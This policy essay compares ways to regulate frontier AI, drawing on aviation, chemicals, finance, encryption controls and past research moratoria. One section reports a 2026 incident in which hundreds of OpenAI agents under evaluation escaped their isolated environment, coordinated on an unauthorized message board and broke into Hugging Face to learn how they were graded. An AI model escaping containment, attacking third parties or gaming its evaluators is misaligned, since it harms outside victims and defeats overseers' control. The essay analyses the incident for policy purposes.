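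Slow adoption also offers less protection against misuse than against job losses. In *Do humans know when to stop?*, Nageswaran relays the journalist John Burn-Murdoch's argument that AI becomes dangerous well before it becomes reliable enough to replace workers. If a system succeeds in half the break-ins it attempts, an attacker who tries ten unrelated targets has a 99.9% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.5^10), whereas an employer would soon get rid of a worker who failed half the time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the underlying point, writing in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

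### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two months later, OpenAI was evaluating its agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Hundreds of them got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that AI agents coordinated on a message board nobody had authorized. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating it. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The columnist Parmy Olson reports that more than 1,200 agents were involved and that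 roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

The break-in fits poorly with treating AI like ordinary software because OpenAI had not released the agents. No customer was using them, so there was no product to patch or withdraw and no regulated use for a rule to cover. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026), a former developer wrote that a program under test used to stay in its test environment unless somebody gave it access to another system. The writer was still not persuaded by most predictions of doom but thought this basic assumption had failed.

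Disclaimers do not apply to this case either. A customer who accepts the terms of use has at least had a chance to refuse them, but Hugging Face had not agreed to let OpenAI test anything on it.

The four conditions held to different degrees:

| Condition | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Small | The known harm was limited, though hundreds of agents took part |
| Visible | The victim noticed and went public before it knew whose agents they were |
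| Reversible | Hugging Face could defend its systems, but nobody can make an intruder unsee private data |
| Instructive | Outsiders learned a good deal, with access that OpenAI chose to give them |

Visibility was the weakest of these in one respect. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown autonomous agent had attacked it, and that OpenAI did not confirm until 21 July that its models were responsible. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, says OpenAI saw warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. She objects to accounts that describe the agents as a civilization or a conspiracy, because they draw attention away from the people who neglected the safeguards. But her account also makes the software default look worse, because it relies on companies to respond when they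 see a fault.

Learning from an AI system's failure is harder than learning from an app's. A programmer can often trace a crash to one line of code, but nobody can do that with a neural network. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says independent investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. If a company can refuse this access, it can limit what everyone else learns from the failure.

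### What the recovery showed

Events after the attack also gave the other side some good evidence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself, because the Trump administration had made the companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Hugging Face used Chinese models instead. A restriction meant to stop attackers had hindered a defender, and openly available models helped make up for it, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

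Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to develop open security tools. Platformer considers it mostly a lobbying effort. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defenses and for the details of the hack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. These are steps toward resilience, but they came after the attack, and Delangue's is still only a request.

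Hugging Face's recovery is better evidence against limiting what released models can do than against pausing training. If a pause had covered the attacking models, the company would not have had to defend itself against them. But a pause would not have protected it from criminals using models that already exist, so it would still have wanted the best defensive tools.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that their original essay had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI abilities develop, and so how quickly hacking in particular could improve. These corrections are substantial because the guide had said that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise at deployment.

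They kept most of the framework. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, but that companies must invest more to control more capable agents. They want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and they suggest standards for how companies are run as a way to "pace the frontier", in Amodei's phrase. They also think the episode supports their belief that dangers grow gradually, because the agents' behavior became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

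Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is less reassured. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. The gradual view is right about the agents of 2026, which left plenty of evidence behind. But the case for learning from failures depends on more capable agents being equally careless, which is much less certain.

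Another problem with resilience is that it requires hospitals, schools, power companies and small government offices to repair their own systems, often with public money. In their May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan called the American government's record on this underwhelming and attributed this to the government's difficulty with normal policymaking. Policymakers may therefore have to choose between a pause that is hard to enforce and repairs that nobody has properly funded.

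### Software that has to wait

Some software already needs approval before use. The Federal Aviation Administration approves flight-control software as part of an aircraft's design, and the FDA reviews the software in an insulin pump before a company can sell the pump.

The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, shows that software failures can do irreversible harm and that the people best placed to learn from them may not believe they happened. Its manufacturer removed the hardware safety locks used in earlier models and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. After early reports, the manufacturer told hospitals that the machine could not have caused an overdose.

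Someone who favors requiring approval for AI can conclude that whether a product is software matters very little, and that the default should depend on the harm a failure could cause. Narayanan and Kapoor can agree, since they want rules to depend on how software is used, and code that is dangerous in one use might be harmless in a video game. Requiring approval also doesn't have to stop all updates. Since 2024, FDA guidance has let makers of AI medical devices submit a plan for future changes, so they can make those changes later without a new application.

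Requiring approval for particular uses of AI would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were not working in a hospital, a cockpit or any other regulated setting.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Export limits on encryption are the best-known American attempt to restrict general-purpose software. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to send it abroad. Officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it to hide their messages.

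The safety of an encrypted message depends on how hard its key is to guess. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, or about 1.1 trillion for a 40-bit key. For most of the 1990s, US companies could freely export little that used longer keys, so Netscape made a web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student in California, used a network of university computers to break a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours.

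The government also proposed backdoors that would let it read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, whose encryption program PGP had spread around the world. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. The investigation ended without charges in 1996. Courts ruled in another case that source code was protected speech, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the export limits.

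Kapoor and Narayanan see this as a warning against extraordinary controls. Encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, which the government's policy would have made less safe. Some of the harm also outlasted the policy, since researchers found in 2015 that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weak export versions. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have sometimes expanded their powers in response to a technology and kept them, as the United States did after terrorists began using dynamite.

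Supporters of restrictions on AI can draw a different lesson from the same case. Code short enough to print on a T-shirt is about the hardest thing for a government to control, whereas training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips. Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it, and the harm officials feared from it was limited. Criminals use it and the police lose evidence as a result, but societies could decide to accept this and change their minds later, which would be impossible after human extinction.

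The difference in scale is a good reason to think that governments could control training more easily than they controlled encryption. It does not help them much with openly released models, which people can copy as they copied PGP. Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP or made it stop working for criminals. A developer can withdraw or change a model that stays on its own computers. When the government used export law against Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could shut them down for everyone and later bring Fable back with a stronger filter.

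## Are there defaults between prohibition and free release?

The US government had no settled procedure for taking Fable out of use and allowing it back, but aviation regulators have one for aircraft. The rules for aircraft, chemicals and stockbrokers all fall somewhere between a ban and free release, and in each field the rules for starting differ from the rules for stopping.

| Field | What a company needs to start | What can stop it later | Who must make the case for stopping |
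|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | A certificate for the design | An order grounding the aircraft | The regulator, which can act first in an emergency |
| Chemicals in the European Union | A registration with safety data | A restriction, or a listing that ends all use without permission | The authorities, but after a listing the company must justify each use |
| Older chemicals in the United States | Nothing | A rule against a specific risk | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
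| American stockbrokers | Membership of an industry body, and exams for staff | A fine, suspension or expulsion for breaking a rule | The industry body |

### Certified once, then free to fly

An aircraft manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets its standards. For example, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which usually means less than one chance in a billion per flight hour. Once the FAA certifies the design, the manufacturer can build thousands of copies, each needing only a much simpler inspection. Airlines can then fly them for decades unless the FAA finds something unsafe.

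The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. Under this system, U.S. airlines had only one passenger death in an accident between March 2009 and the end of 2018, but the Boeing 737 MAX showed how delegation can fail.

The MAX was an update of a jet from the 1960s, so Boeing mainly had to show that the changes were safe. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically, using a reading from a single sensor. Several things then went wrong:

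- Boeing made MCAS much stronger during development. An early safety assessment assumed that it could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees, and do so repeatedly. Key FAA staff did not know this.
- By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.
- Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had not told the FAA.
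- Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most airline pilots had never heard of it.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to handle the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

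China grounded the MAX the next day, and Europe followed. On 12 March the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but it did so on 13 March, after satellite data showed how similar the two flights had been.

Doubt about the MAX's safety should have kept it on the ground before certification, but once it was certified, the FAA let it keep flying despite doubt, even after the agency's own staff produced a frightening estimate of the risk. A regulator that relies on withdrawing products therefore has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough to withdraw one. The FAA seems to have learned this. In January 2024, it grounded 171 aircraft the day after a panel blew out of a different version of the MAX in flight, although nobody had died.

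The 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX was a pause with conditions for resuming. Boeing had to make the MCAS flight-control software compare two sensors and activate only once per event, and pilots needed new training. The FAA let the MAX fly again on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. European regulators waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume flights until January 2023.

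### Amodei's aviation agency

In his June essay, Amodei named the FAA as the model for AI regulation. Anthropic (2026) explained when the government might act in a framework published alongside the essay. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

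Under the framework's main option, an agency could act on four kinds of violation. Three are procedural: a company has not published the required reports, its outside evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, or the evaluator had too little time or access. The fourth is a finding by the company or the evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could then fine the company, bar it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

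So the company has to prove only that someone competent has examined the model properly, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to prove that its aircraft is safe.

Anthropic also suggested ways to stop the agency from abusing its power. One would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. The Fable shutdown shows why a company might want that. But a regulator under this rule could have struggled to ground the MAX, whose paperwork was in order and whose manufacturer still called it safe after the second crash. The regulator would have had to show that the evaluation was defective, which took investigators months. Another option would require the agency to go to court but allow temporary orders for imminent dangers, which would leave it freer to respond to a surprise.

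The framework does better on delegation. Evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer, whereas Boeing's approvers were on its payroll. The government might also assign evaluators at random so that companies could not shop for a lenient one. OpenAI had published a weaker plan eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

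### No data, no market

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, a rule known as "no data, no market". Companies had registered about 21,500 substances by the last big deadline, in May 2018.

Registration is easier than approval because the European Chemicals Agency checks that the file is complete but does not have to agree that the substance is safe before sales begin. The agency has to examine only 20% of files more closely (5% before 2020), so a substance with poor data can stay on sale for years.

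The authorities can restrict a substance if they show that it poses an unacceptable risk. The list of restrictions has about 70 entries, some covering whole families of chemicals. For 59 especially worrying substances, companies must stop all use by a set date unless they get permission. To get permission, a company must show that it can control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. This is close to the two-stage burden that one of Elmore's commenters proposed, in which the authorities show that the substance is hazardous and each company then justifies its own use.

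The United States did nearly the opposite. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market. To restrict one, the EPA had to prove an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. It needed some evidence of risk or widespread exposure before it could order a company to test a chemical, though testing was often the best way to get that evidence.

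The US Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos and issued it in 1989, but a court overturned most of it in 1991. In the first 40 years of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the agency restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, including PCBs, which Congress had told it to restrict.

A 2016 reform dropped the least-burdensome test, made it easier to order testing and required the EPA to have at least 20 high-priority chemicals under evaluation at any time. The agency still has to find an unreasonable risk before it can restrict a chemical. By the end of 2024 it had issued final rules on five chemicals under the new system, including the one type of asbestos still imported. If each evaluation takes three years, the EPA would complete about seven a year with 20 under way at a time, and would need some 6,000 years to evaluate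 the roughly 42,000 chemicals in active use. Most of them don't need a full evaluation, but a regulator that must prove the danger will not evaluate many.

Some AI proposals resemble the European rule. In November 2026 Australia announced plans to require frontier AI companies, as a condition of operating there, to allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet said which models the law would cover. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil combine their markets and admit only models that have undergone testing and independent audits.

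The effect of a default also depends heavily on how it treats products already on sale. American chemicals law exempted existing chemicals, which badly weakened regulation because companies keep using the same chemicals for decades. Exempting existing AI models would matter less, since companies replace most of them within a year or two. But people can keep using an openly released model for as long as they like.

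### An industry that polices itself, under supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes rules, licenses brokers, watches for market manipulation and punishes violations. Although the firms fund it through fees, it has power over them because a firm generally cannot sell securities to the public without joining, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals.

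In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write tests that the companies had not seen.

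At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, the same period as in Trump's June executive order. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. Hassabis did not say who would have to show that the tests worked, or by when. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary review but wanted a precise timetable for making the system mandatory. Amodei's agency, by contrast, could block a model from the first day.

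The comparison with FINRA is mostly about who runs and pays for the regulator. FINRA disciplines people and firms for their conduct but does not certify that a share is a safe investment. The mandatory test in Hassabis's plan is closer to aviation regulation.

Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if it judged one necessary, but he named no trigger. American stock exchanges have a clear trigger for pausing. They normally stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020, and nobody had to prove that the fall was irrational. An automatic pause in AI training would need an equally simple measure, and AI has none. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, say that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. They would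 rather certify a company's processes and monitor them continuously than certify one model at one moment. The growth of MCAS after its early safety assessment is a good argument for their approach.

### Who would control the regulator?

FINRA's critics complain that it is lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn gives the example of FINRA's power to label risky brokerages as "restricted", which it did not use in the first year. A consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies paying for their own evaluation to banks paying credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They want the writing of safety standards to be funded only from outside the industry.

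This would help, but the FAA gets no membership fees from Boeing and still relied on Boeing's engineers. AI regulators would have the same problem, because the companies employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models.

Government supervision has also been disappearing from the plan. In July the White House was considering a body that would report to the SEC, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. Li Jia of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had set out its enforcement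 powers. Li adds that Meta and many open-source developers would probably escape the first round of assessments, and that some in the industry feared the body would become a barrier to new competitors.

On 29 September six companies, including those three, signed a one-page White House accord promising outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks the accord risks only embarrassment, while brokers can lose the right to work for breaking FINRA's rules. TechCentral quoted Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, as saying more generally that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard".

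### Would it cover Chinese models?

Hassabis wants the same tests for every frontier model, wherever it comes from, but TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to them. If passing became a condition of selling in the United States, the rule would cover any Chinese company that wanted American customers. European chemicals law works this way by requiring someone in Europe to register imported substances. Such a rule would be harder to enforce for open models because, unlike imported chemicals, anyone can download them without going through customs.

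David Sacks, who has left his White House post but still advises Trump on technology, thought the push for government approval of AI models was helping China catch up. After the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled a strong new model, Kimi K3, in July, he blamed America for "tying itself in knots". This is unconvincing because the government had first blocked an American model only five weeks earlier, and a frontier model usually takes much longer than that to develop. American companies could still lose their lead if the approval process is long.

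Kahn raises the harder problem that a government could build a dangerous model for its own army and never sell it, so no rule about market access would apply.

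## Have past moratoria ended, and what did they achieve?

The 737 MAX flew again after 20 months because Boeing had a known fault to fix and regulators could check the repair. A moratorium on a whole line of research is harder to end because people may disagree about what needs fixing. Opponents of an AI pause warn that temporary halts become permanent, while supporters point to halts that ended, and this section includes examples of each.

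| Moratorium | Who called it | Scope | Planned end | Actual end | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | The United States, Soviet Union and Britain | All nuclear test explosions | After one year | September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed | A surge of tests, then a 1963 treaty that allowed only underground ones |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Eleven American scientists | Two types of experiment | Once scientists had assessed the hazards or could contain them | February 1975 | Safety guidelines |
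| Genetically modified (GM) crops, 1998 | Several European governments | New approvals in the European Union | Once the EU had rules on labelling and tracing | May 2004 | Those rules, and later national bans on growing GM crops |
| German reactors, 2011 | The German government | The oldest reactors, and longer lives for the rest | After three months | Never | A law closing every reactor |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | Experiments that could make H5N1 flu spread between mammals | After 60 days | January 2013 | Extra review before funding |
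| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | The US government | Federal money for some work on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | Once a new policy was ready | December 2017 | Case-by-case review |
| Gain-of-function research, 2025 | The US government | Federal money for dangerous work on any pathogen | A new policy was due in 120 days | Still partly in force | A funding ban, published in July 2026 |

Four of the seven moratoria set an end date or deadline at the start, and all four ran past it. This suggests that a six-month AI pause could last longer than six months, though only one of the four became a permanent ban.

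### Gene splicing

In 1973 a team in California copied toad genes inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The same method might also work with genes that produce toxins or cause tumors. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes this experiment as the catalyst for the moratorium.

The following July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiments. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg and colleagues admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that waiting would hold up some worthwhile research.

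Under the recombinant DNA moratorium, scientists could resume work once they had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. When about 150 of them met at Asilomar in February 1975, they still had few data on the hazards, as Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy*. So they relied on containment and agreed to resume most of the work.

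The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, each type of experiment had a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers, and a level of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

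After the 1974 moratorium, researchers collected evidence on safety while working under strict rules, which the NIH relaxed as the evidence came in. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health. If the 1974 letter had demanded proof of safety, the moratorium might have lasted for years, because it had stopped some of the experiments that could have supplied the proof.

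The moratorium on recombinant DNA research prevented no accident that anyone knows of. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, thought its main achievement was public trust, since the scientists who raised the alarm had the most to lose from a halt. He is hardly a neutral judge, having chaired the committee that wrote the letter calling for the moratorium, but it fits his view that Congress considered several bills to control the research and passed none. The public was not entirely reassured, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, stopped the riskier experiments for about seven months after the NIH guidelines came out.

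Berg doubted that the same method would work for later disputes. In 1975 the scientists agreed before a lasting opposition had formed, and they all wanted the research to continue. Later arguments, such as the one over embryonic stem cells, involved business interests and religious conflicts that a meeting of experts could not settle. AI already involves business interests, whereas Genentech, the first big company based on recombinant DNA, opened only in 1976, after the moratorium ended. A year later, researchers at the University of California who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

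### Nuclear tests

By 1958, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests was frightening people around the world. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in March, and in August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviets and the British did the same. The three countries would use the time to negotiate a permanent ban (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

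The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how to detect violations. A conference of experts had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But underground explosions can look like earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By late 1962 it was asking for eight to ten inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

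Time reported that Eisenhower extended the American halt to nuclear testing by two months in 1959, overruling the Defense Department. After that he declared the United States free to resume, but it didn't. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later.

The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space, where fallout was worst and cheating was easiest to detect. This was a gain for public health. A government study later estimated that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. But the treaty did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers kept testing underground. The moratorium gave the world almost three years with little new fallout and the negotiators some practice, but it didn't produce the comprehensive ban that was its purpose.

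### Research on dangerous viruses

In 2011 two laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days while governments discussed it, but they did not resume it until a year later.

The US government's own pause began on 17 October 2014 and covered new and continuing federal funding for projects likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It ended on 19 December 2017, after the health department had completed a framework for reviewing proposals one at a time, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

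The pause had been only partial, since the NIH allowed ten of the 21 projects first stopped to continue. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, Francis Collins, who ran the NIH, told reporters that the new policy was no great change because the agency had gone on funding some of this work. The review had produced a procedure, but scientists who had wanted the pause were still not persuaded that the benefits exceeded the risks.

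The disagreement returned after the COVID-19 pandemic, which some people blame on a laboratory accident. A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research and gave his science office 120 days to write a replacement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the office had missed its deadline.

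The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It permanently bars federal money for research that makes a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could do serious harm to society. Research that only might do so can get money after an independent panel reviews it, but it stays suspended until the panel exists and each agency has issued its own guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027. Scientists whose work may turn out to be allowed had already waited more than 14 months when the policy came out.

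Even under this stricter policy, private laboratories can still do the forbidden work without federal money. According to the policy, stopping them would take a new law.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The EU stopped approving new GM crops after October 1998, without formally announcing a moratorium. In June 1999 five governments, including France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. Those rules took full effect in April 2004, and the next month the European Commission approved imports of a GM sweetcorn. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the moratorium had caused undue delay.

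The EU's pause on GM crops formally ended as planned, because its supporters set a condition and the EU met it. Imports of GM animal feed became routine, but cultivation remained limited. In 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban growing GM crops without showing a safety risk, and more than half did. In 2024, European farmers were still growing only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved in 1998.

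### Germany's three months

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Three days later Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a recent decision to let German reactors run longer, then ordered the seven oldest to shut down for three months while experts reviewed their safety. An eighth reactor was already offline.

In May the reactor safety commission found German plants better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been, and a separate ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. At the end of June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the eight reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because of a gas shortage.

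Germany's reactor closures increased deaths from air pollution. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how Germany would have made its electricity if the first reactors it closed had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. In an early version of their study, they estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year. In the published version, from 2022, they estimated the total cost to society at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, most of it from those deaths. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato calculated in 2019 that Germany could still prevent about 16,000 deaths and 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2035 if it cut coal instead of its remaining reactors.

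These estimates are good evidence that closing reactors before coal plants was a mistake, but weaker evidence against moratoria, because Germany had decided to leave nuclear power long before Fukushima. A 2002 law would have closed the last reactor in about 2022. Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only in late 2010, and the opposition had promised to reverse the extension. The moratorium therefore suspended an extension that was three months old, and Germany went back to its earlier plan. Some of those deaths would probably have happened without the moratorium.

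The safety review made little difference, which should worry supporters of a pause. Merkel had not said which finding would let the reactors restart, so a fairly reassuring one had no effect.

### The long American drought

The United States also had a declared nuclear pause. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences until 1980. But it did not approve the construction of another plant until 2012, mostly because no one was applying to build one.

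Critics of regulation blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, for the rising cost of American reactors. The agencies kept adding requirements, sometimes when a plant was half built, and builders had to tear out finished work. The rule that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" sets no dose below which further reductions are unnecessary, so any saving in cost could make another precaution look reasonable. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared construction costs in several countries. American costs rose steeply from the late 1960s, but South Korea's fell, which suggests that reactors do not have to get more expensive.

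Others blame economics. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, and utilities had ordered reactors to match. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to less than half that rate, and utilities cancelled dozens of orders before the Three Mile Island accident. High interest rates then made slow projects ruinously expensive. A 2020 study led by Philip Eash-Gates at MIT found that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from expenses such as engineering services and worker supervision. It also found that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings.

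Regulation and high interest rates each made the other's effect worse, so nobody can say exactly what share of the drought each caused. Suppose a utility has borrowed $1 billion and new rules delay its plant by five years. The delay adds about $610 million in interest at a 10% rate, but only about $160 million at 3%.

Permission to build was not enough to end the pause in US reactor construction. The two reactors approved in 2012 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened about seven years late and cost around $35 billion, more than double the original estimate, partly because American companies had lost the expertise to build reactors. This is a serious warning for anyone planning a pause, because the official halt after the Three Mile Island accident ended in about a year, yet the industry took more than 40 years to complete a reactor it had started after the accident.

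### Could an AI pause become indefinite?

Barnett used both nuclear examples in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. In 2023 he put the chance at 10% to 50% that legal restrictions with no fixed end would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He saw three ways this could happen:

- Governments could ban AI openly, as many have banned human cloning.
- They could keep extending a temporary pause, as Germany did.
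- They could regulate so strictly that building AI would be legal but impractical, as he thought had happened to American nuclear power.

Some people would want the pause to continue for reasons unrelated to safety, such as protecting jobs. He also saw no way to prove an AI system strictly safe, so he expected that the pause would naturally be extended.

Barnett thought a long pause would be hard to enforce. The price of computing had halved every two or three years, so even if a ban on hardware raised prices tenfold, progress could bring them back down in about a decade. Better algorithms would reduce the cost further. Any country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich. Barnett compared this to tax havens, which survive even though most governments want them gone. He concluded that holding a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state. During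 the pause, people would go without the cures and wealth that AI might bring.

His historical argument sorts moratoria into those that governments quickly lifted and those that became law. He puts the 1958 nuclear test moratorium in the second group, but it collapsed, and about 250 explosions followed before the treaty. He puts the 2014 funding pause in the first group, but it returned in 2025 in a stricter form. Real moratoria don't fit neatly into his two types, but the funding pause still supports his worry because it shows that lifting a moratorium may not end it permanently.

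One commenter thought a pause would hardly make a police state more likely, because people and governments would much rather resume AI development than live under one. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. That shows autocracy is common, but not that the world would unite under an autocracy to stop AI.

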